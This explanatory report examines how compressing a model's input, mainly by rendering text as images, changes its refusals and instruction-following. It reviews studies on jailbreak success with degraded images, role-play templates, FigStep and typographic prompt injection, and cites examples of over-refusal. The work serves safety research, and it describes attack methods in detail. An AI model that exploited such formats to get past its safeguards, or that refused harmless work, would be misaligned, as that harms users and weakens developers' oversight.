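# How compressing a model's input affects its safety: text as images, token pruning and shortened context

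## What does it mean to compress a model's input, and why could that affect safety?

A large language model takes in text as tokens, fragments of a few characters each, and predicts the text that follows one token at a time. The more tokens it processes, the more it costs to run and the more its users pay. Input compression reduces the number of tokens or the memory each one takes up. Some methods cut words. Others keep the words but change their input representation, the form in which content reaches the model, for example by turning a page of instructions into a picture of that page or a handful of numerical vectors.

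Developers mostly judge these methods by whether the model still answers questions correctly, which doesn't test whether it still behaves safely. AI companies train their models to decline dangerous requests and to prioritize some instructions over others, mostly on ordinary text. A model may therefore answer questions about compressed content correctly but refuse, obey or forget different things than it would with the original.

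### One paragraph, two routes into the model

*Text or Pixels?* (Li, Lan and Zhou, 2025) illustrates the idea with a short story. Sofia leaves her laptop on a desk in a shared office, and a colleague borrows it for a demonstration and leaves it charging in a meeting room. The model has to say where the laptop is now. The story takes up 90 tokens as text.

When the story is given as text, a tokenizer splits it into fragments called tokens, and the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. In each of the model's layers, a step called attention adds information to each token's vector from the vectors of the tokens before it, and another step transforms each vector separately. By the last layers, the vector of the prompt's final token contains enough information about where the laptop went for the model to start answering.

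On the image route, software first typesets the story as a picture of a page. A multimodal model, which accepts images as well as text, cuts the picture into square patches. A separate neural network, the vision encoder, turns the patches into vectors, and a projection layer maps those into the format the language model uses for text. The resulting vision tokens pass through the same layers as the question about Sofia, which stays as text. In the illustration, the picture becomes 50 vision tokens, each representing a region of the page that may contain half a word or several words.

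The saving arises because an image's token count depends on its size in pixels. Anthropic's *Vision*, a documentation page for its Claude models, gives the count as one token per patch of 28 by 28 pixels, or ⌈width/28⌉ × ⌈height/28⌉, with both quotients rounded up. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels therefore uses 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens whether it is blank or covered in print. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels and multiplies the count by 1.2 for its GPT-6 Astra model, so an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels uses 1,229 tokens. Under either rule, smaller type fits more text into the same number of tokens, until the type is too small for the model to read.

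Longer inputs take more computation and memory. Attention relates every token to the others, so its computation grows with the square of the length, and 2,000 tokens take about four times as much as 1,000. The model also stores intermediate results, called keys and values, for each token it has read so that it need not compute them again. This store, the KV cache, grows with every token. The problem is worse for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Anthropic notes that each step's request includes the full conversation history, so a long manual at the start of the conversation is sent again every time.

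The compression ratio is the number of original tokens divided by the number left. Li and colleagues tested how high it can go in models that had not been trained for the purpose. They hid a number in a long passage, rendered the passage as an image and asked the model for the number, using 100 random passages per model. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open Chinese model, could take in about 2,370 text tokens through 998 vision tokens, a ratio of 2.4, with 98% accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini needed 1,258 vision tokens for about the same amount of text, a ratio of 1.9. Accuracy dropped sharply when the text was denser than this. Using fewer tokens did not always make answers faster. At these settings, Qwen's response time fell from 5.1 to 3.4 seconds, while GPT-4.1-mini's rose from 0.6 to about 2 seconds.

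### The family of techniques

Rendering text as an image is one of several ways to compress a model's input. The methods differ in what information they discard and in who decides to use them.

| Technique | What changes | What can be lost | Who usually applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual text rendering | Text becomes an image, which the model reads through its vision encoder | Exact characters, small print | Application developers and users |
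| Token pruning | Software discards the vision tokens that it scores as unimportant | Whatever those regions showed | Model developers, companies that run models |
| Token merging | Software combines similar vision tokens into one | Fine differences between regions | Model developers, companies that run models |
| Learned-vector compression | A trained encoder turns a passage into a few vectors | Wording, and any chance for a person to read the input | Developers with access to the model's internals |
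| Prompt shortening | A program or a smaller model deletes or rewrites words | Qualifications, exceptions, detail | Application developers |
| KV cache trimming | The system drops stored keys and values of earlier tokens | Later access to those tokens | Companies that run models |
| Quantization (of inputs, activations or the KV cache) | The system stores numbers with fewer bits | Numerical precision; every token stays | Companies that run models |
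| Compaction | A shorter version, usually a model's summary, replaces an agent's earlier history | Anything the summary leaves out | Agent developers, often automatically |

Li and colleagues compared rendering text as images with two tools that shorten prompts. Select-Context keeps the words that a small language model finds hard to predict, on the theory that predictable words carry little information. LLMLingua-2 trains a network to decide whether to keep each token. When GPT-4.1-mini summarized news articles, rendering them as images beat both tools while using fewer tokens, an average of 225 in place of 693, but did slightly worse than the full text. Learned vectors can compress text much further. The same paper cites xRAG, which replaces an entire retrieved document with one vector and reaches a compression ratio of 50.

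A person can proofread a shortened prompt or a summary, but not a vector. The right-hand column matters because a business that writes careful instructions for its assistant also cannot tell, from the text it sends, whether the company running the model trims the cache afterwards.

### Text as images, from research to daily use

Two research systems from October 2025 made visual text rendering a serious option. In the first, *DeepSeek-OCR*, Wei, Sun and Li (2025) of the Chinese company DeepSeek trained an encoder and a small language model together to read pages back from very few vision tokens. (OCR, optical character recognition, converts pictured text into characters.) The encoder first divides a page of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 4,096 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. One part of the encoder processes these locally, and a compressor then reduces them sixteenfold to 256 tokens. The encoder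 relates all parts of the page to one another, the computationally intensive step, only after this reduction.

The main result is about 97% precision at compression ratios up to ten and about 60% near twenty. The test used 100 English pages of 600 to 1,300 text tokens each. With 100 vision tokens per page, precision was 96.8% on pages of 900 to 1,000 text tokens. With 64 vision tokens, it was 59.1% on the longest pages, but there were only four of them, so the lower figure is rough.

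A later critique, *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), tested one text at increasing lengths, using the mode that uses 256 vision tokens per image. At 2,500 text tokens, roughly tenfold compression, the output was almost perfect. At 3,000, the system invented the first half of a sentence. At 3,500 and 4,000, the output kept nothing of the original, and from 8,500 it was only meaningless page code. An error rate can't be estimated from one text, and Wei and colleagues measured about 90% precision between tenfold and twelvefold compression on their own pages. But the test shows that, at compression levels too low to produce gibberish, the system can still write fluent sentences that were never on the page.

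Wei and colleagues also suggest that a chat system could render older turns of a conversation as images and shrink them further as they age, so that the distant past blurs, much as it does in human memory. They consider this forgetting a feature, but if a conversation opens with the rules, the rules would blur first.

In *Glyph*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) rendered text as images to fit longer texts into a model's context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once. *Jane Eyre* is about 240,000 text tokens long, too long for a 128,000-token window, but it fits when rendered as images, which take about 80,000 vision tokens. The researchers trained an existing vision-language model further on rendered text and used another language model to search for good fonts, layouts and resolutions. The resulting system averaged 50.6% on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks,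 at a compression ratio of about 3.3. Qwen3-8B, a text-only model of similar size, averaged 47.5%.

How much accuracy a model loses through compression depends on the resolution. On the Ruler benchmark, which tests retrieval from long texts, Glyph scored 72.2% at an average compression ratio of 4.0, 91.2% at 2.2 and 94.7% at 1.2. Comparable text-only models scored between 86% and 89%. Cheng and colleagues left out one task, copying long random identifiers, because vision-language models do so badly at it. They also warn that font, spacing and resolution noticeably affect the results. Findings from one style of rendering may therefore not hold for another.

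Commercial models can now do much of this without special training. pxpipe, an open-source tool by Steven Chong, runs on the user's computer between Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and Anthropic's servers. It converts large tool outputs, older conversation history, tool documentation and the system prompt (the standing instructions from the agent's developer) into dense images, and leaves recent turns as text. Chong claims that this cuts the total bill by 59 to 70 percent, according to The Decoder's *Open-source tool pxpipe hides text in PNGs* (July 2026).

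The project's worked example uses about 48,000 characters of system prompt and tool documentation. They take up about 25,000 tokens as text and about 2,700 as a single image, a compression ratio of about nine. Each text token holds about 1.9 characters, and each image token holds nearly 18. The image measures 1,573 by 1,248 pixels, according to Pkg Stats' *pxpipe-proxy*, a copy of the tool's earlier documentation. Anthropic's rule gives 57 × 45 = 2,565 tokens for an image of that size, close to the stated 2,700.

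Other published figures are quite different. The Decoder gives one character per text token and 3.1 per image token. The same numbers appear at the top of pxpipe's page, where they describe dense content in real Claude Code traffic. Further down, the page gives 18.9 characters per token for a tightly packed image. The worked example is consistent with this higher figure but not with the lower pair. Over a whole working session, the compression ratio is much lower than nine because much of the traffic stays as text. In the project's two coding tests, requests shrank by 60% and 65%, a ratio of between 2.5 and 3.

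The example also depends on the model. Anthropic caps images at 4,784 tokens for its newer models and 1,568 for the rest, and scales down larger images before the model processes them. On one of the older models, the same page would be scaled down, making its tiny letters even smaller.

With pxpipe, models lose exact details. The project hid strings of 12 random characters in dense images and asked models to reproduce them. Claude Fable 5 returned 13 of 15 correctly, Claude Opus 5 returned 2, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol returned none. The wrong answers were plausible strings, and the models gave no warning of the errors. The documentation explains that a model never processes separate characters when it reads an image, so when the pixels leave a letter unclear, it fills in the letter based on its expectations about language. The models still retained the general meaning. On 98 questions about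 decisions, names and values in earlier conversation, Fable 5 answered all correctly, Opus 5 answered 94 and Sol answered 83. In 19 pairs of runs on hard programming tasks, Fable 5 solved 14 with images and 15 with text.

These are small tests by the tool's own developer, and rendering settings differed between some of the models. They are fair evidence that a strong model can work from pictures of its instructions. But neither they nor the accuracy tests for DeepSeek-OCR and Glyph measure whether a model treats instructions in a picture as something to follow.

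### What safety training leaves inside a model

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Developers then train it further on examples and ratings of good behaviour. Safety training is the part of this further training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and a reply that declines a request is called a refusal. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. It should be high for harmful requests and close to zero for harmless ones, because a model that refuses everything isn't useful.

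Safety also depends on whose instructions the model follows. The software around a chat model marks which text is the system prompt, which is from the user and which is the model's own replies. Developers put their rules in the system prompt and expect the model to follow them even when a user asks for something else. Instructions in material the model reads along the way, such as a web page or an email, should carry no authority.

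A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants an instruction in material the model will read, such as a line on a web page telling it to forward the user's files, hoping the model will follow it against the user's wishes. Researchers report the attack success rate, which is the share of such inputs that produce the unwanted behaviour. Studies define success differently, so their rates are hard to compare.

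Researchers study why a model refuses one input and answers another by examining its hidden activations, the vectors that its layers compute between input and output. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier trained on activations from labelled examples. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight and uses the sum to predict a property of the input, such as whether the request is harmful. If the probe predicts accurately on new examples, the activations contain information about that property, but the probe alone cannot show whether the model uses it.

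Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, went a step further and intervened. They ran 13 open chat models, with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and averaged the activations for each group. Subtracting one average from the other gives a vector,

r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions),

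and this vector points from the harmless group towards the harmful one. The researchers computed it at many places in each model and kept the version with the clearest effect on behaviour. When they erased this component from the activations, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests began to comply. When they added it, models refused harmless requests; one declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses might be dangerous. They called it the refusal direction. For any input, one can measure how far its activations lie along this direction, and so compare the same request in two representations.

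In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later computed separate directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. The directions were related but clearly distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet pushing a model along any of them had almost the same effect, making it refuse more of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.

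Results can also depend on how a direction is measured. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares refusals with wrong answers and shows that the direction between two group averages can differ from the one a probe finds in the same data. The line between the averages lay mostly along dimensions where individual examples varied widely. The probe gave those dimensions less weight and so separated individual examples better. Two studies that disagree about whether an image "activates the refusal direction" may therefore be measuring different directions.

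Recognizing harm and refusing are separate inside the model, and this is the most important refinement for input compression. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes 2025 work by Zhao and colleagues, who found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction just after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model's activations still marked the request as harmful. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar separation in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. Harmful and harmless requests hardly overlapped along the harm direction, and the cosine similarity between the harm and refusal directions was only 0.16.

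### Three ways for safety to fail

Suppose a company saves money by converting its assistant's rules and the documents the assistant reads into images or summaries, and the assistant then does something it should have refused to do. There are at least three possible causes, each requiring a different fix.

A model may have understood a harmful request in compressed form and answered it anyway, though it would have refused the same words as text. It could transcribe the request if asked, and its activations may even represent it as harmful. Refusal rates can fall in this way when requests arrive as rendered text. To confirm this explanation, a tester has to check that the model could read the request, because a harmless answer to an illegible image is not a jailbreak and a refusal is not evidence of good judgement. The natural remedy for this failure is safety training on requests in the new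 form.

Compression could also leave an instruction intact but change how much authority the model gives it. If a rule is moved from the system prompt into an image, the model may treat it as an attached document to consult rather than a rule to obey. According to its documentation, pxpipe keeps some additional system instructions as text so that they keep "system-level salience". This design choice hints at the same worry, but it is not evidence of how large the effect is. A model could also give a line in a screenshot more weight than the same line on a web page. Reading tests will not detect either problem, so a test has to put two instructions in conflict and check which one the model follows.

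The remaining possibility is that the rule was no longer there. A prompt shortener deleted the exception, a cache dropped the tokens, or a summary left out the prohibition. Training can't make a model follow a rule it never received. The remedy is to leave the rule uncompressed or to insert it again after compression. Asking the model to repeat its rules is a useful check only if somebody compares the answer with the original. Compression can introduce errors without any sign that something is wrong, as it did with random strings, so a spending limit of $500 could come back as $5,000 and still look like a valid rule.

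## Do models refuse harmful requests less often when the text arrives as an image?

Models sometimes refuse harmful requests less often when the text arrives as an image, and the sharpness of the image makes a large difference. They refuse sharp images of harmful requests about as often as typed ones, though the rate is somewhat lower in some tests and higher in others. One large study found that refusal rates drop steeply when the text is degraded but still readable, as it tends to be after aggressive compression. Most of that drop appeared when the requests also contained a jailbreak.

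### Refusal at different resolutions

Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, measured reading and refusal on the same images. They took harmful queries from three public test sets, removed near-duplicates and rewrote each of the remaining 770 as a role-play, a common kind of jailbreak. They rendered each query at nine resolutions between 15 and 300 dots per inch, with a font and layout based on the efficient settings that Cheng and colleagues had found for Glyph. To measure reading, they asked each model to transcribe the images and calculated the share of characters it got right. To measure refusal, they had three language models judge every response, and a person decided the 4.1% of cases where the judges disagreed.

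The attack success rate (ASR) rose and then fell as image resolution increased. At the lowest resolutions, the models complied with almost no requests because they could read almost none of the text. At intermediate resolutions, they generally read more than 80% of the characters correctly and complied much more often than at either extreme. At the highest resolutions, they transcribed the text almost perfectly, and the ASR was low, close to its level for typed text.

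The table compares typed queries with images at the resolution where each model complied most.

| Model | ASR, typed text | ASR, image at worst resolution | Characters read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 42.9% | 92.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0% | 40.8% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7% | 32.5% | 84.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6 | 17.3% | 47.1% | 77.7% |
| GLM-4.5V | 29.2% | 66.7% | 95.5% |
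| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 31.4% | 67.4% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 35.3% | 69.7% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 36.7% | 86.2% | 95.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 57.5% | 98.1% |
| Intern-S1 | 90.8% | 95.0% | 91.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with none of the typed queries but with 42.9% of the images. Intern-S1 refused hardly any typed queries, so images could barely raise its compliance. Queries in Chinese showed the same pattern, with ByteDance's Doubao complying with 16.7% of sharp images and 39.0% of degraded ones.

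Low-resolution images also use fewer tokens, which might itself have weakened refusal. To test this, the researchers padded the degraded images to use as many tokens as the sharp ones. Qwen3-VL's ASR was 69.4% with padding and 67.4% without, against 35.1% for sharp images. Doubao's was 42.1% with padding and 47.1% without, against about 5% for sharp images. Refusal therefore weakened because the text was degraded, not because there were fewer tokens. But lowering the resolution to save tokens also degrades the text, and the sharp images used eight to ten times as many tokens as the degraded ones.

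### How much of the effect comes from the jailbreak?

All the figures above come from queries placed in the role-play template. Song and colleagues also tested two of the models without the template, and the effect was much smaller.

| Input | Doubao, plain request | Doubao, with jailbreak | Qwen3-VL, plain request | Qwen3-VL, with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed text | 0.0% | 17.3% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
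| Sharp image | 3.5% | 5.2% | 3.1% | 35.1% |
| Degraded image | 9.2% | 47.1% | 11.7% | 67.4% |

For a plain request, moving from typed text to a degraded image raised compliance by 9 points for Doubao and 12 for Qwen3-VL. With the jailbreak, the increases were 30 and 36 points. The paper describes the weakness as independent of the jailbreak template, and it does persist without one, but the increases for plain requests, which show the effect of the image form by itself, are much smaller. The jailbreak results are relevant to a company that renders its users' messages as images, since an attacker can include a jailbreak too.

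The table also shows that, with the jailbreak, Doubao complied with 17.3% of the typed queries but only 5.2% of the sharp images, a result the paper doesn't discuss at length. So even in this study, putting text into an image sometimes made a model safer.

Reporting each model's worst resolution out of nine also makes the results look more dramatic than a typical resolution would. Chance explains little of this, since with 770 queries the margin of error on Claude's 42.9% is about 3.5 points either way. A developer could still choose the worst resolution by accident. Eight of the ten models read over 90% of characters correctly at their worst resolution, so a developer who checked only reading accuracy might have approved it.

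Reading accuracy is only a rough guide to whether a model could read the harmful request. A conventional text-recognition program read only 67.7% of the characters in the degraded images. Multimodal models can do better, partly by guessing from context. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* found that DeepSeek-OCR's accuracy fell from about 90% to 20% when the researchers scrambled the text so that the model could not rely on its knowledge of language. In a role-play prompt, where the harmful request is only part of the text, a model could score 92% overall and still misread the few words that make the request dangerous. Models may therefore have complied in some cases because they misread the request. The judges did look for harmful content in the answers, which limits how often this can have happened, but the study does not report accuracy on the harmful words alone.

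### Is the model overloaded, or just unfamiliar with blurred text?

Song and colleagues explain their results with a hypothesis they call "cognitive overload". They suggest that working out the blurred letters uses up resources the model would otherwise use to judge whether the request is harmful. They compare this to a person hearing a pun, who has to decode the sounds before noticing what the sentence really means.

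Researchers trained a linear probe on each of the model's layers to tell harmful from harmless typed text, using 240 examples, a fifth of which they kept for testing. They then applied the same probes to images of text without retraining them. The probes recognized harmful requests in the early layers when the images were sharp, but only in deeper layers when the images were degraded. In the early layers, harmful requests in degraded images looked much like harmless ones. Earlier research had suggested that models decide whether to refuse largely in their early layers. If so, information about the harm in a degraded image may arrive too late to affect the decision.

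The delay fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that the model runs out of resources. A standard language model does the same amount of computation on each token whether the text is sharp or blurred. Padding the degraded images gave the models many more tokens to compute with but did not restore refusal, which counts against the hypothesis if "resources" is meant literally.

A simpler possibility is that safety training contained few harmful requests in blurred type, so the model never learned to refuse in response to the activations that blurred type produces. The probes, trained only on typed text, would fail for the same reason. Song and colleagues reject this explanation because, in a plot of one model's activations, degraded images were mixed in with sharp ones, while illegible images formed their own clusters. They made the plot with t-SNE, which reduces thousands of dimensions to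 two while trying to keep similar items close together. But two groups can overlap in such a plot and still differ along the dimension that controls refusal. A better test would be to include degraded harmful requests in safety training. If the model then refused them at the same resolution, a lack of capacity could not have been the cause.

### Transcribe first, judge second, answer third

Song and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't depend on which explanation is right. They instruct the model to write out the text in the image, assess whether that text is harmful, and only then answer or refuse. When the model makes its judgement, the request is already in its context as ordinary text, the form in which safety training works best.

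On degraded images, Qwen3-VL's attack success rate fell from 67.4% to about 4%, and the other models improved similarly. The researchers also tested the models on 300 harmless questions about documents. Three models refused none of them and answered more accurately than before. GPT-4.1's score for matching the correct text rose from 0.21 to 0.36, probably because writing out a page helps a model read it.

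The method made responses 102% longer on average, which may be acceptable for a short request. But long documents are the main reason to render text as images, and fully transcribing one would mean generating nearly all the tokens that compression had removed. A developer could limit the transcription to the user's own message, but then harmful material elsewhere in the images would go unchecked.

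It is also unclear whether the transcription or the instruction lowers ASR. The instruction explicitly tells the model to look for harm and refuse it, which might lower ASR without any transcription. The study's ablations, which remove one component at a time, do not separate the two effects. Harmless questions about documents are also an easy test for false refusals, and innocent requests that sound dangerous would be a harder one.

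### A study in which images made two models safer

*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026), a study by Cisco researchers, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers gave 1,000 adversarial prompts to four models, both as typed text and as images of black type on white in twelve font sizes. They call this "typographic prompt injection", but the prompts are harmful requests, most of them written as jailbreaks, so the study measures refusal rather than prompt injection as defined earlier. A GPT-4o judge counted an attack as successful if the answer contained useful harmful information, even if it also included warnings.

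| Model | ASR, typed text | ASR, smallest type | ASR, highest of the twelve sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 0.3% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 1.2% | 21.6% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 85.0% | 15.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct | 48.9% | 23.9% | 48.2% |

GPT-4o and Claude complied with harmful requests much less often when the text arrived as an image than when it was typed, even at the font size that produced the most compliance. Mistral complied somewhat less often with images, and Qwen about equally often. In every model, compliance was lowest for the smallest type, rose quickly as the type became readable and then levelled off. There was little sign that it fell again at larger sizes. Claude's rate peaked at one of the smaller sizes, but only 3 to 5 points above its rate at larger ones.

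Results on blurring conflict more clearly. When Balakrishnan and colleagues blurred the images heavily, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 18.0% to 0.7% for Claude and from 74.5% to 26.7% for Mistral. A moderate blur changed little. Song and colleagues tried a range of blur strengths and reported that blur raised ASR from 3.5% to 46.9% for Doubao and from 8.1% to 64.9% for Qwen3-VL. Both results could occur if ASR rises and then falls as blur increases. A light blur leaves the text clear, a heavy one makes it unreadable, and only something in between would weaken refusal. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested only two strengths, so they could have missed that range. They also didn't measure how much of the text the models could read, so we can't tell where their images fell on the curve.

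Part of the gap between typed text and images comes from how one type of attack works, not from safety training. In 229 of the prompts, the attack was a gibberish-looking string of characters that a computer had optimized to make a model comply. These strings work by giving the model an exact sequence of text tokens, which a picture of the string doesn't produce. On these prompts, GPT-4o's ASR fell from 76.4% as text to 4.9% as images. Without them, images still lowered both models' ASR, but the gap shrinks from about 28 points to 15 for GPT-4o and from about 28 to 23 for Claude, as recalculated from the study's figures for each type of attack.

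### Does embedding distance predict which images work?

The Cisco team also looked for a cheap way to predict when an image attack will succeed. A multimodal embedding model turns a text or an image into a vector, and it places texts and images with similar meanings close together. Balakrishnan and colleagues scaled the vector i for each image and the vector t for its source text to length one, and measured the distance between them:

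d = ‖ i/‖i‖ − t/‖t‖ ‖.

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and about 1.41 if they are perpendicular. With one embedding model, the average distance fell from 1.27 for the smallest type to 1.09 for the largest.

Across the twelve font sizes, attack success rates were higher at shorter embedding distances. The correlations ranged from −0.71 to −0.93 (−1 is a perfect inverse relationship), depending on the embedding model and the model under attack. Rotating, blurring or recolouring the images gave similar results, although one of GPT-4o's two correlations narrowly missed statistical significance.

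Legibility probably explains much of this. Very small or heavily blurred text is far from its source in the embedding space, and the model also can't read it. Once the text is large enough to read, enlarging it further keeps reducing the distance, but the attack success rate stays about the same. The distance also doesn't identify the more dangerous prompts. The type of attack with the shortest average distance never succeeded against GPT-4o as an image, while another type with a longer distance succeeded 38.4% of the time.

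In Cisco's blog post about the study, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues suggest that companies could use the distance to flag risky images before a model processes them. But the study measured the distance between each image and its source text, which a company receiving an unknown image doesn't have. The company would have to transcribe the image first, and could then run an ordinary text filter on the transcript. The post also proposes comparing images with known attacks, which might be more practical, but the study did not test that.

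### Open models from FigStep onwards

Researchers knew that images could get past refusal well before anyone used them to compress text. In 2023, Gong and colleagues introduced FigStep, an attack that puts a harmful request in an image and adds harmless text alongside it. It succeeded 82.5% of the time across six open models. The attack no longer works against some closed models. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) tested it with 313 harmful requests. It succeeded at most 1% of the time on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 13%, 29% and 73% of the time on three open models.

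Downer, Craven and colleagues (2025), in *Text2VLM*, built a tool that adapts text-only safety tests by moving the harmful phrases of each request into an image and leaving the rest as text. They tested four open models, two sizes each of LLaVA and VILA, on requests about cyberattacks, hate speech and bad medical practice. The models refused less often when the harmful phrases were in the image. The drop was largest for the medical requests, most of which the models had refused as text. They had refused few of the cyberattack and hate speech requests even as text, so those refusal rates had less room to fall.

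On a control set of harmless questions, the models understood nearly everything as text but considerably less when part of the question was in an image. Refusals may therefore have fallen partly because the models misunderstood some requests and gave harmless, irrelevant answers. Downer and colleagues report that refusals also fell among the requests the models understood, but they counted every refusal as evidence of understanding, so the two measures are not independent. The tool also shortens requests of more than 200 characters before converting them, so some text and image versions differed in wording as well as format. The study is reasonable evidence of a weakness in small, older models, but it doesn't establish how large the weakness is. Downer and colleagues expected leading models to handle the format better but did not test any.

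Two papers from 2026 tested newer open models and moved the whole request into the image. Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, found that this raised the attack success rate by an average of 11.6 points over typed text in three models, from the Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA families. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, compared ten vision-language models (VLMs) on 472 harmful requests without jailbreak templates. In the image condition, the picture contained the harmful text, and a neutral typed question asked the model to explain how to do what the picture showed. Eight of the ten models refused less often than with typed requests, but the average drop was only about 5 points. The refusal rate of GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking fell the most, from 79.2% to 61.7%. Qwen3-VL-32B's rate barely changed, from 97.8% to 97.6%, and Gemma-4-31B's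 rose from 94.5% to 99.5%.

This comparison is inexact because the images came with a neutral question, while the typed requests were worded differently. In the same study, models given the same neutral question refused photographs and generated pictures of harmful scenes less often than pictures of harmful text. InternVL3.5-8B refused 57.8% of the harmful scenes and 89.2% of the pictures of text. This suggests that when a model can read the words in an image, much of its text-based safety training still applies.

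### What could reconcile the results?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 became less safe with images in Song and colleagues' test and safer in the Cisco test. It refused every typed query in the first test, so images could not make it safer. In the Cisco test, it complied with nearly half of the typed prompts, which left plenty of room for improvement. These baselines differ largely because the studies used different jailbreaks. Song and colleagues used a single template, while the Cisco team used a mixture of attacks from an existing test set and switched off the hosting company's safety filters. A study's conclusion about images can therefore depend on how well its attacks work as text.

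Image sharpness probably explains some of the remaining variation. Results for crisp images are fairly similar. Most open models refuse slightly less often, while a few others refuse slightly or much more often. The large drops in refusal come from degraded text, and only Song and colleagues tested it at many resolutions while also measuring legibility.

A model can also fail to comply without refusing. The Cisco prompts asked the model to follow instructions in the picture, and models may give such instructions less weight. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) found that rendering documents as images reduces how often models follow planted instructions on average, though not for every model and type of instruction. Some of the apparent safety gain for GPT-4o and Claude could come from this lower weight. It would still prevent harm in the test, but it might equally stop the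 model from following harmless instructions.

The mere presence of an image can also change how readily a model refuses. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white picture to typed requests, 655 of them harmful and 1,319 harmless but risky-sounding. They used a measure from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two things apart from how cautious they are. If H is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones, its refusal threshold is

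c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A lower c means that the model refuses more of everything.

The blank image clearly changed the threshold for refusing in 17 of 22 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. A setting is an open model with its reasoning mode on or off. With the blank image, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 74.1% of the harmless requests, up from 40.0%, and one version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 29.3% of the harmful requests, down from 61.8%. An ordinary photograph had much the same effect as a blank image, while filler text of similar length mostly did not.

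This matters for every study that compares typed requests with images, because moving a request into a picture both changes the form of the words and adds an image. A simple before-and-after comparison mixes the two effects. The effect of adding an image may also help explain why similar models behave differently. With a blank image, the "instruct" version of Qwen3-VL-8B became stricter, while the "thinking" version, which reasons at length before it answers, became looser. Song and colleagues tested larger thinking versions of Qwen3-VL, and the Cisco team tested a small instruct version. But adding an image can't explain the inverted U, because every point on that curve involved an image.

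Small layout details can also affect how often an attack succeeds. Chen and colleagues built the same attack image with two treatments of padding and borders, and on Gemma-3-4B it succeeded 60% of the time with one and 41% with the other. They ran each prompt only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but it is larger than many of the differences between text and images reported above. Few studies vary the layout.

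### Newer models

The closed models in these paired comparisons are old by late-2026 standards. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 2025. The evidence for newer models is indirect. *PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks with harmful text inside images were still the most effective kind across a group that included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it did not test the same requests as plain text.

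The newer open models that Zhang and colleagues tested included Qwen3.8-27B. Adding a blank image made no clear difference to its threshold, and it refused over 90% of harmful requests with or without the image. This is mildly encouraging, but the requests were typed, so the result doesn't show how the model would respond to a request in small or blurred print.

There seem to be no refusal rates comparing the same requests sent as text and as images for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Tools such as pxpipe already send dense images to models of this generation, which can read smaller type than their predecessors. Better reading could improve safety if it lets a model recognize harmful requests in type that an older model could only partly read. It could also just move the vulnerable range to smaller type, which developers have more reason to use because it saves more tokens.

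## Do models obey instructions less when they arrive as an image?

Most models do, at least when the instruction in the image conflicts with a typed one. A model that follows a command in an image when it has no other instructions will often ignore the same command when the user has typed a different one. This can protect users, because models are less likely to obey an attacker's instruction hidden in a document once software turns the document into an image. But models could also be less likely to obey a developer's rules if the developer renders them as an image to save tokens.

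### A typed instruction against a pictured one

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, first tested this with 21 pairs of conflicting but harmless instructions, such as replying "HELLO" or "GOODBYE", writing about a cat or a dog, or answering in French or German. Six models received one instruction of each pair as text and the other as an image. The researchers swapped which instruction was the image and varied the order, giving 420 queries per model. They phrased both instructions the same way and used no system prompt, so only the format could favour one over the other.

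When the models received a single instruction, they nearly always followed it, whether it was typed or in an image. When they received one of each, every model followed the typed instruction more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so about twice as often. Kimi-K2.6, an open Chinese model, did so about 300 times as often, following the instruction in the image only once or twice in 420 queries.

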